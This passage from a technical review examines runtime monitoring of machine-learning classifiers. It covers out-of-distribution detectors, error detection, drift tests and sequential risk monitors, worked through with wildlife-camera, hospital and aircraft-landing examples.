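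Labels based on the data set can also conflict with what an image shows. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose OOD set included one of the classes that the model had been trained on. Fixing this raised the AUROC from 0.326, far worse than guessing, to 0.911. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) covers the opposite case. Its OOD images come from the ImageNet validation set, which by convention counts as entirely in-distribution. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, every detector built on a supervised classifier also accepted most of the OOD images. This is a failure if the aim is to catch images that don't belong to any known class, but correct if the aim is to catch images from another source.

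Researchers also disagree about whether images that have changed in appearance but not in label are OOD. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), an early study counted all such images as OOD, while later work counted them as in-distribution because a good classifier should be able to handle them. A third approach counts an image as in-distribution only if the classifier gets it right. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, includes tests that combine new classes with changes in appearance.

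Runtime monitoring relies on the assumption that test data share the training distribution in three places. Benchmarks use it to label the test split as in-distribution. Engineers use it when they set the monitor's threshold, because they treat the calibration photos as representative of future normal photos. The published AUROC or FPR95 also depends on it, because these metrics are measured on normal data from the same source as the training data and on one particular choice of abnormal data.

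Scores from one field may not carry over to another either. *MOOD* (2026) notes that detectors commonly exceed an AUROC of 0.85 on image benchmarks. In its own tests, where models predict the properties of materials, the best detector that had no OOD examples to learn from averaged 0.531.

### A million photos

Suppose the wildlife classifier receives a million photos, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are out of distribution. The detector catches 90% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. That makes 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only about 1.8% of the alarms are correct.

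This would be an excellent detector by the usual standards. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98. Its FPR95 is 10%, compared with an average of 33% for energy in the table above. The trouble is that ordinary photos outnumber OOD photos by 999 to 1. In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, and the detector flags a share c of those and a share a of the others, then

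share of alarms that are correct = π · c / (π · c + (1 − π) · a)

A stricter threshold would raise the share of alarms that are correct, but the detector would miss more OOD photos. With the same bell curves, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.03% before half the alarms were correct. The detector would then catch only about 31% of the OOD photos. A conformal threshold that strict would also need more than 3,000 calibration photos.

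The same arithmetic applies to detectors of other things. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose alarms were correct 95.5% of the time, on average, in two collections where at least 82% of the items were of the kind it was built to detect. In a third collection, where only 10.5% were, 18.3% of its alarms were correct, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images are AI-generated, about nine in ten alarms from a combination of several detectors of such images would be false.

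Now suppose the ecologist replaces the cameras with ones that render colours slightly differently. The classifier names animals as accurately as before, but the detector's false-alarm rate rises to 15%. This produces about 150,000 false alarms, and only 0.6% of all alarms are correct. The 15% is invented, but we should expect some rise, because *ImageNet-OOD* found that all the detectors it examined react to changes in appearance.

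The conformal guarantee doesn't cover photos from the new cameras because they are not exchangeable with the calibration photos. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal p-values to generative design, mentions extensions to covariate shift, but recalibrating with recent photos would be simpler. That would bring the false-alarm rate back to about 5% without new labels. The engineer would first have to notice the change and decide that it was harmless. The detector might also catch fewer OOD photos after recalibration, since the scores of ordinary photos would now be closer to those of OOD photos.

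Whether the extra alarms are mistakes depends on the monitor's purpose. The photos come from a different distribution, so a monitor meant to detect distribution shift should flag them, but the ecologist gains nothing from checking them.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores such as MSP and energy measure how unsure the classifier is about the label, while the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

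To show how features can fail, researchers trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could separate those classes from dogs. The network was 95% accurate on the three classes. But its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The score's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

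A better distance measure can't help if the features don't contain the necessary information. To test this, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both in-distribution and OOD photos. A real detector would not have the OOD photos in advance. The in-distribution photos were from ImageNet, and the hardest OOD photos were of classes not among ImageNet's 1,000. Even with features from the largest network they tried, the oracle's AUROC on those photos was more than five percentage points short of perfect.

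Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any method based on the same features. That claim is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can draw only flat boundaries. It would fail if OOD photos surrounded the in-distribution ones on all sides, even though distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. The experiment is still good evidence that much of the information needed to tell the groups apart is missing from the features, or at least hard to extract.

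They also found that detectors make poor use of the available information. When they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given OOD set from ImageNet, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others. This illustrates in practice the proof by Zhang and colleagues that no score works against every alternative.

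Scores based on uncertainty fail in two ways. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so the classifier is uncertain about the label even though the photos are in-distribution. The scores separated these photos from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A network can also be confident about images unlike its training data. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about close-ups of striped textures as about ordinary photos.

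Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the average FPR95 for MSP was 66.5%. In the example of a million photos, a detector with that rate would catch about 335 of the 1,000 OOD photos instead of 900, and raise the same 49,950 false alarms.

Li and colleagues found similar failures with text. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions, which were absent from its training data. The scores had an FPR95 of at least 95%, no better than chance. This result is less worrying than it looks because the captions call for the same three labels as the training data. The model may label many of them correctly, and a user might want the monitor to accept those.

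### Attempts to fix the scores

Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies. One of them, combining features with logits, helped for some networks on textures but gave no consistent advantage on other out-of-distribution sets.

Another remedy, called outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most OOD sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. For the ecologist, outlier exposure could help the monitor catch new species but make the classifier less accurate on known species photographed by new cameras.

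One can also add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Some researchers prefer to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right model given limited data. It shrinks as the training set grows, because more data leave fewer plausible models. But OOD inputs can still occur, and in the experiment by Li and colleagues, detection got worse as they added training data.

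Larger networks with broader training helped, and Li and colleagues recommend them, but a wide gap remained between the best detector and the oracle. Broad training may also fail to cover a specialised subject. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three detectors based on CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, and found they generally did worse on its specialised images than detectors made for the purpose.

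A generative model avoids the classifier's blind spots, but a better model of normal data can still be a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a detector models the normal data as a Gaussian with mean μ and flags values with low density. The correct model, μ = 0, gives −2 and 2 the same density and has an AUROC of 0.86. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the normal data much worse, but it ranks lower values as more normal and its AUROC rises to 0.92. The AUROC improves only because the OOD data happen to lie to the right of the normal data.

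### Replies to the objection

One reply is to narrow the definition of OOD. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) counts only inputs from unknown classes as OOD, and presents 1 − MSP as a baseline estimate of the probability that an input is one of them. Under that definition, a detector doesn't need to flag images just because they come from a new camera, and uncertainty about the label is at least related to what the user wants to know. But the detector can still miss an input from an unknown class if the classifier is confident about its label. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

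*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives a stronger answer for detectors trained on outliers. It analyses a version of the energy score in which training lowers the energy for normal data and raises it for outliers. With ideal training, the score is equivalent to that of a classifier trained to tell normal data from outliers. It therefore estimates whether an input came from the normal data, even though the network has no class for "anything else". In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training reduced the average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3%.

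The equivalence holds only for the outliers used in training. *AP-OOD* (2026), which improves detection for text, acknowledges that it is hard to find training outliers that fully represent the inputs a system will receive in use. So Li and colleagues' objection still applies when the engineer can't predict what the OOD inputs will be like, which is when a general-purpose monitor would be most useful.

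The best defence of detectors trained without outliers is that their failures follow a pattern. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) point out in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the Mahalanobis score did well on small data sets, seemed unstable on ImageNet, and largely recovered once researchers normalised the features. They conclude that the principle behind the score was sound but the raw features didn't suit it.

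They then tested whether an engineer could predict which detectors would suit a given network. They took eight measurements of its features on the training data, such as how tightly each class clusters around its average. A simple model used only these measurements to shortlist detectors. They fitted this model on networks of one design and applied it to networks of another. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best one available than any single fixed choice did, reducing the average gap by 55% to 80%.

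This is useful because it requires no OOD data for the new network. The comparison somewhat overstates the shortlist's value because it counts only the best detector on the list, and an engineer without OOD data wouldn't know which one that was. It also measures only how close the shortlist comes to the best existing detector. If a network's features for cats and dogs are nearly the same, even the best detector that uses those features will fail to flag most of the dogs.

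## Does in-distribution mean that the model is right?

The ecologist installed a monitor to get correct labels. Flagging every photo from an unfamiliar source achieves this only if the classifier is right about familiar photos and wrong about unfamiliar ones. The *WILDS* results fit that condition poorly. The classifier mislabelled 24.3% of the photos from the training cameras, and a perfect detector of new cameras would have let all of those errors through. About 72% of the labels it threw away would have been correct.

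### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a runtime monitor by how well it catches the model's errors. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which f is correct. With Ω(x) for the correct answer, this is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Inputs that a classifier f gets wrong are out-of-model-scope (OMS). An ideal OMS monitor rejects exactly these inputs, while an ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects exactly the inputs that are out-of-distribution, whether or not f classifies them correctly. Retraining the classifier changes the ideal OMS monitor, because the new network makes different errors, but it doesn't change the ideal OOD monitor.

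The same detectors can be used to find out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs or to find the model's errors, and only the measure of success differs. Guérin and colleagues see OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, based on the belief that a network predicts correctly on data like its training data.

Detecting OOD inputs is an imperfect stand-in for detecting model errors. Rejecting an OOD input that the model handles correctly discards a correct answer and makes the system less available to its users. Even an ideal OOD monitor lets through the model's errors on in-distribution inputs, which is usually more dangerous. Hodge and colleagues give an example of such an error, in which developers tune a traffic-sign detector for the best overall score and it never learns one particular sign.

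### Brightened photos

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photos by increasing amounts. The accuracy of their network, a ResNet-34, fell from 93.7% on the original photos to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It is hard to say where in this series the photos become out-of-distribution. At a factor of 2, they have clearly changed, but the network still classifies four out of five correctly.

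One could call a set of photos OOD if a network's accuracy on it drops below a chosen limit. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition less ambiguous, but it depends on the network and applies only to sets, not to single photos.

Suppose a system receives 9,000 original photos and 1,000 brightened by a factor of 3, and a perfect OOD detector rejects exactly those 1,000. The network makes 567 errors on the original photos and 448 on the brightened ones, 1,015 in total. The detector catches 448 of them, or 44%, and discards 552 correct answers. The same calculation for the other brightness levels gives:

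| Brightness factor | Accuracy on the 1,000 brightened photos | Errors caught | Correct answers discarded | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 196 | 804 | 26% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 448 | 552 | 44% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 621 | 379 | 52% |

Even a mediocre error detector could do better. At a factor of 3, a detector that caught 60% of errors and rejected 5% of correct answers would catch 609 errors and reject only 449 correct answers.

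Guérin and colleagues call the OMS aim unambiguous, but it requires every input to have a correct answer. They object to OOD detection by asking whether a heavily brightened photo still shows a dog. The same question is just as much a problem for model scope, because nobody can say whether the network was wrong about a photo without knowing what the photo shows. Model scope also includes lucky guesses. A network that guessed at random among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would be right about 10% of the time, and no monitor could identify which guesses were right.

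### What a perfect OOD detector misses

To see how much these differences matter in practice, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three in-distribution data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained test images altered by adversarial attacks. They tested each pairing on two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

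They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of where every image came from. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected. For new classes, the median recall across 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks.

They also measured precision, the share of rejected inputs that the network had got wrong. It was always 1 for new classes, which no network could label correctly. Precision dropped substantially for the other OOD sets.

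Both results follow from the error rates. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let e_P and e_Q be the network's error rates on in-distribution and OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector rejects the OOD inputs and nothing else, so

precision = e_Q

recall = π · e_Q / (π · e_Q + (1 − π) · e_P)

Recall therefore depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. For a network with 6.3% error on ordinary images and 100% error on new classes, recall is 94% if half the images show new classes and 14% if 1% do.

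This makes the median of 0.93 look high for real use, where new classes are usually rarer than in a benchmark. Suppose again the ecologist receives a million photos, and 1,000 show new species. At the error rate for the training cameras in *WILDS*, the classifier would mislabel about 243,000 of the others. A perfect detector of new species would catch 1,000 of roughly 244,000 errors, or 0.4%.

### Choosing and fitting a monitor

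Even as an imperfect stand-in for error detection, OOD detection could help in choosing between monitors if the best OOD detector were also the best error detector. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on both tasks. Four used the network's outputs: MSP, energy, and a version of each with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations in the network. The other two, the Mahalanobis score and Outside-the-Box, used the network's features. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and flags anything outside them.

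The results differed between the two aims. Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs, and ReAct's benefit was clearest when the aim was to catch errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD tests are not a reliable way to choose an error monitor. Their significance tests treat the 54 scenarios as independent, but all of them reuse the same three data sets, so the exact differences between monitors are less certain than the tests suggest. For monitors that need a threshold, the researchers also used the best value for each test, which an engineer could not do before deployment.

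The OMS aim also suggests that engineers should fit monitors only on training images the network classifies correctly, since the others are poor examples of safe input. A network usually misclassifies a few of its training images, and the ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of 50,000. Even a few can affect Outside-the-Box, because a box must include the most extreme image. If the correctly classified cats have values between 0 and 5 on some feature and one misclassified cat has a value of 20, the box runs from 0 to 20.

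Dropping the misclassified training images raised the monitor's mean recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision was 0.68 both times, although a statistical test detected a slight fall. The gain is small but takes almost no effort, since the engineer already has the labels.

### Outlier labels and failure labels

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar criticism of how researchers test OOD detectors. Researchers often say they want to catch a classifier's failures, but then measure whether the detector recovers an "outlier label" that does not depend on the classifier. A detector therefore gets credit for accepting in-distribution images, even those the classifier gets wrong.

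A measure of how well a score separates errors from correct answers can improve even when the system gets worse. This can happen because some monitoring methods change how the classifier is trained, and the change may add errors that are easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the error rate among accepted predictions over all thresholds, which also takes into account how many errors the classifier makes. Suppose a classifier gets one of four photos wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest score, the error rate is 1/4 when the monitor accepts all four and 0 when it accepts the highest-scoring three, two or one, for an average of 0.06. If the wrong one has the highest score, the error rates are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, for an average of 0.52.

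They used this measure to compare methods from four research fields that had mostly been tested separately. Their tests included the wildlife photos from *WILDS*, tissue images, and CIFAR photos with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. MSP, a simple method from 2016, performed best overall.

Later comparisons mostly gave similar results. In their 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues cite a study by Averly and Chao, who tested five scores on new classes and on changes in appearance. MSP was the best overall, though not for every data set and model. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection were generally worse at detecting failures.

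### New classes as a separate aim

For some users, an unfamiliar input matters even if it causes no error. An ecologist may want to see every photo of an unknown species to study the species or add it to the training set. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label suits some problems, such as anomaly detection without a classifier. They suggest that tests on new classes leave out the ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, so that accepting those images doesn't raise a detector's score.

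*ImageNet-OOD* also defends new-class detection as a goal, for data collection and for systems that continue to learn. Its test set consists of photos of new classes that otherwise resemble ImageNet as closely as possible. The photos come from the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so both sets were collected the same way. The researchers excluded classes that overlap with ImageNet's, such as frozen dessert, which includes ice cream. They also excluded classes that people can't easily tell from ImageNet's in photos, such as viola, which resembles violin. About 20 hours of selection by hand and a six-hour review left 31,807 photos of 637 classes.

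Two newer detectors, ViM and ASH-B, had beaten MSP by 4.3 and 5.5 points of AUROC on an older test set, whose new classes came from another source. On the new set, ViM did no better than MSP, and ASH-B did 0.3 points worse. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from differences in appearance between the two sources.

The researchers then scored the same detectors under both aims on a mix of ordinary ImageNet photos and the new set, and averaged the results over 13 networks. Max-logit is the largest logit.

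| Score | AUROC for new classes | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Max-logit | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 65.9% |

Max-logit is slightly better than MSP at finding new classes but worse at finding errors. This is odd, because every photo of a new class is also an error. The two scores ranked photos of new classes almost the same, but max-logit ranked in-distribution photos that the network got wrong as more normal than MSP did. That helps when the aim is to find new classes but hurts when the aim is to find errors.

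Photos of several objects may be part of the reason. Suppose a photo shows an orange and a lemon, and the network gives each a logit of 12 and everything else a logit near 0. The MSP is close to 0.5, which suggests low confidence, but the max-logit of 12 is high. Accepting the photo is right if the goal is to detect whether it shows a known class, but if the correct label is "orange" and the network answered "lemon", it also means accepting a wrong answer.

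Changes in appearance make new classes harder to find. In a test that mixed sketches of known classes with photos of new ones, a random sketch had a more normal energy score than a random photo only 40% of the time. In another example, the researchers zoomed in on a photo of an ostrich. The network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the photo's ViM score was more normal than those of over 99% of the new-class photos, but afterwards it was more normal than those of only 62%.

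When only an image's appearance changes, most users want the model to still answer correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that designers try to build networks whose predictions stay the same under such changes. The better they succeed, the less those predictions can reveal a change. An engineer who wants to detect one anyway, perhaps to find a dirty lens, would do better to measure the image directly.

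### Combining two scores

If new classes and ordinary errors are different problems, a monitor could use a separate score for each. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that accept a prediction only when an out-of-distribution score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. The paper counted a prediction as a success only if the input was in-distribution, the label was right and the monitor accepted the prediction.

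Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are successes with the share of in-distribution inputs that lead to a success. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, MSP alone scored 57.0 out of 100 when the OOD images were very different from the training images, such as digits and textures. Adding the most helpful second score raised this to 59.2. When the OOD images were more similar to the training images, the most helpful second score raised F1 from 67.4 to 67.7.

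These figures assume the best possible thresholds for each test. Two scores can therefore never do worse than one alone, because the engineer can set the other threshold low enough to accept everything. A more realistic test was to set the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then apply them to the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| F1 score on CIFAR-100 and MNIST | Thresholds set with CIFAR-10 | Best thresholds for MNIST |
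|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| MSP and ReAct | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second score still improved performance by 1.6 points, but the wrong thresholds reduced it by 5.9. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of out-of-distribution input to expect would face the same problem.

### Inputs that nobody tested

This difficulty suggests a defence of OOD detection. Guérin and colleagues say that error detection is easy to evaluate because researchers have labelled data and can see where the network goes wrong, but this is true only of the inputs those researchers collected. A monitor that catches 90% of errors on blurred and brightened photos may catch far fewer on photos taken through an icy lens if nobody tested it under those conditions.

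A perfect OOD detector would avoid this weakness because it would accept only inputs from the training distribution. The error rate among accepted inputs would then be the one measured on the test split. In the brightness example, it would stay at 6.3% even if the 1,000 unfamiliar photos showed something nobody had anticipated. That guarantee would require discarding the 552 answers, which might be worthwhile for an aircraft.

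Real OOD detectors offer much less. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of the 9,000 ordinary photos and 33% of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones, which was the average for the energy score in the tests by Liu and colleagues. If the network gets every unfamiliar photo wrong, and the false alarms fall equally on its right and wrong answers, the error rate among accepted photos is

(0.063 × 8,550 + 330) / 8,880 ≈ 9.8%

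Without a monitor, the error rate would be 15.7%. But the 33% was measured on six known image sets. If the detector accepted 95% of the unfamiliar photos, the error rate would be 15.7% again, the same as with no monitor. Hodge and colleagues also warn that models that do well on known OOD data may do poorly on unseen OOD data.

The defence therefore works for an ideal OOD detector, but it gives little reason to prefer existing ones to error detectors, since engineers can measure either kind only on inputs they have. Where labelled examples exist, there is a strong case for scoring a monitor by the errors it catches. An OOD detector could still be useful alongside an error detector, because the two may miss different errors.

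### One layer among several

Hodge and colleagues describe OOD detection as only one part of monitoring an autonomous system, alongside checks on the sensors, the surroundings and the model's outputs. They also note that different problems may need different responses. For example, a car might have to treat a blurred road sign differently from a type of sign that was not in its training data.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies this to software that finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft lands. It combines three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for, such as certain weather or times of day. The second checks for OOD inputs within that domain, and the third checks the network's internal activity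 or outputs for signs that its answer is wrong.

The first kind of monitor often needs no machine learning. If engineers designed the runway software for daylight, the time and the aircraft's position can show that a night landing is outside its domain, even if the image looks ordinary to a detector. An OOD monitor might catch an unusual pattern of snow on the runway in daylight. The third kind is meant to catch errors on ordinary images, which the other two would miss.

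Dario and colleagues treat out-of-distribution inputs as threats rather than failures, because the network may handle them correctly. For the same reason, they distinguish out-of-distribution monitoring from out-of-model-scope monitoring, and they say that researchers often fail to do so.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), another study of landing systems, gives the third kind of monitor a different target. It counts an input as within the model's scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its final stage has been shown to rely on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the answer, even when the image looks normal and the network is confident. Unlike the definition by Guérin and colleagues, this one doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a monitor can apply it during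 a landing. But an answer can still be wrong when those features are present, so the two definitions will sometimes classify the same input differently.

More monitors also mean more false alarms. If each of three monitors independently rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, together they reject 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The ecologist then has more photos to sort by hand, and an aircraft needs another way to find the runway whenever a monitor rejects an input.

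## How can a deployed system tell that its data have changed?

The ecologist can compare a month of photos with a reference batch from the training cameras instead of judging each photo separately. Engineers call this kind of procedure a drift monitor. It checks for evidence that the deployment distribution Q has moved away from P.

A batch of photos can provide strong evidence of a change even when each photo provides little. Suppose 34% of photos are empty under P and 50% under Q. An empty photo is then about 1.5 times as probable under Q as under P, and a photo of an animal is about 0.76 times as probable. If the photos are independent, these ratios multiply, so a batch of 50 empty photos and 50 photos of animals is about 220 times as probable under Q as under P.

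### Comparing two batches

That calculation requires knowing Q, whereas a two-sample test needs only the two batches. Its null hypothesis is that both batches came from the same distribution, and the test rejects that hypothesis when they differ by more than chance would explain.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many such tests in *Failing Loudly* (2018). Most of them first reduce each image to a few numbers, because tests on raw pixels tend to lose power. These numbers can be the probabilities that a trained classifier gives to the possible labels. The reference images then have to be ones the classifier did not train on, since it is usually more confident about its training images and the difference would look like a shift.

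For the wildlife classifier, this gives 182 numbers per photo. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two batches on one of these numbers. For every value z, it computes the share of photos in each batch whose number is below z, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 photos in each batch, chance produces a gap of more than about 6 percentage points only 5% of the time.

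But running 182 tests creates 182 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each test uses a level of about 0.0003, and the gap must exceed about 9 points to trigger an alarm. Suppose the classifier gives "empty" a probability above 0.5 for 34% of the reference photos and 45% of the new ones. The gap is then at least 11 points, so the monitor raises an alarm.

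Another test, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares all the numbers at once. It uses a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If the averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.18. If the batches had the same source, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to 0. To see how large a value chance can produce, the engineer pools the photos, then repeatedly splits them at random into two batches and recalculates the result. If nothing has changed, the real value should be in the top 5% of these results only 5% of the time.

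Both tests treat the photos as independent, so bursts from a camera can cause false alarms. *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (Li, Mueller and Yao, 2025) describes a way to check for such dependence within a single batch. The test compares the similarity of items close together in the sequence with that of items in general.

### Which test works best

Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding noise, altering images adversarially or removing images of one class, among other changes. They varied the strength of the shift, the share of images affected and the batch size, from 10 to 10,000 images. Across these shifts, tests on the outputs of a trained classifier were best at detecting the change.

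Lipton and colleagues had earlier explained why this should work for label shift. Let C be the table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. The frequencies of its answers are then C · P(y). If C is invertible, any change in the class frequencies also changes the answer frequencies. C is not invertible if, for example, the classifier answers "curassow" for every turkey and every curassow, because replacing one species with the other would not change the answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked surprisingly well for other kinds of shift, where this argument doesn't apply.

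No single test has clearly replaced maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One newer version uses a neural network to learn which similarities matter. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, compared the two on tissue images from different hospitals, allowing 10% false alarms. With 10 images, the newer test detected the shift 42% of the time and the older one 16%. With 50 images, the older test did better, detecting it 87% of the time compared with 69% for the newer one.

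### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Because all these tests use only inputs, they cannot detect a change in the correct labels if the distribution of photos stays exactly the same. This could happen when a new group of ecologists starts to label bursts frame by frame. Using the classifier's predictions, features or confidence doesn't help, because these are calculated from the photos. A monitor without labels is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm before and after the change.

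A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would thus raise an alarm 5% of the time, even if the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 95% to zero. A larger batch or a better network would not help.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists new guidelines and shifts in clinical practice among the causes of changes in medical data. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a disease, it needs diagnoses made under the new definition to detect the effect on the model's accuracy.

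### Differences that do no harm

Like OOD detectors, tests on inputs can react to changes that don't matter, and larger batches make this more likely. Suppose the share of empty photos rises from 34% to 35%. With 1,000 photos in each batch, a test couldn't distinguish this rise from chance, but with 100,000 in each, the difference is 4.7 times its standard error, so the test would reject the null hypothesis.

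Real distributions are almost never exactly equal, so a monitor with enough data will nearly always detect a difference. Suppose an ecologist's classifier correctly labels 90% of empty photos and 70% of the others. If the share of empty photos rises from 34% to 35%, its accuracy goes from 76.8% to 77.0%, which gives the ecologist no reason to act.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then have a person label the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model does badly on those images, the shift may be harmful. This method needs few labels, but it can exaggerate the problem. If 1% of photos now come through a dirty lens, the chosen photos may all be smeared and mostly misclassified, even though overall accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point.

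### The price of labels

An engineer can check whether the model still works by measuring its error on recent labelled cases. Dolin and colleagues describe two versions of this test. One checks whether performance has dropped below a fixed minimum, and the other checks whether it has fallen by more than a tolerated amount from its level before deployment.

Suppose a hospital requires 95% accuracy and wants to detect a fall to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual formula for the number of cases, with 1.645 and 0.842 as the corresponding points of the bell curve, is

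n = ((1.645 · √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 · √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05)² ≈ 150

This is approximate because errors come in whole numbers. An alarm triggered by 13 or more errors in 150 cases has a 3.8% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detection. Lowering the threshold to 12 raises these chances to 7.3% and 83%.

About 150 cases are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 90%, but detecting a fall to 94% takes about 3,100. If the 95% is an estimate from an earlier sample, the hospital needs about 340 cases from each period to detect the fall to 90%. To check a group that makes up 5% of patients, it would have to label about 3,000 randomly chosen patients to get 150 from that group. Labels can also arrive late, as with Hand's two-year loans, and by then the model has made many more decisions.

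### Checking as often as you like

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. If its data never change, a hospital that runs a new test every week has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year. It could make each test stricter, but it would have to decide beforehand how many tests to run.

Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running total of the evidence. One type, the conformal martingale, tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the data have changed. Each new input gets a conformal p-value, which is small if the input looks unusual compared with the earlier ones. The test then multiplies the gambler's money by, for instance, 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it.

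If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values (with ties broken at random) are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average multiplier is then exactly 1, so the game is fair. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 units still has an expected total of at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The engineer can therefore check the total after every input and raise an alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

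A conformal martingale still tests for any change, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) applied the sequential approach to the model's risk instead. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, explain how their test works. Before deployment, the engineer calculates an upper limit U₀ on the model's risk under P. During deployment, labelled cases give a lower limit L_t on the average risk so far, which has to hold at every time t at once. The monitor raises an alarm when

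L_t > U₀ + tolerance

Suppose the model was wrong on 5% of 10,000 cases before deployment. Hoeffding's inequality gives U₀ = 6.4%, with a 2.5% chance that the true risk is higher. If the hospital tolerates an increase of 2 points, the alarm sounds when L_t passes 8.4%. If L_t also has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee requires independent cases and a bounded loss, but no assumption about how the distribution changes.

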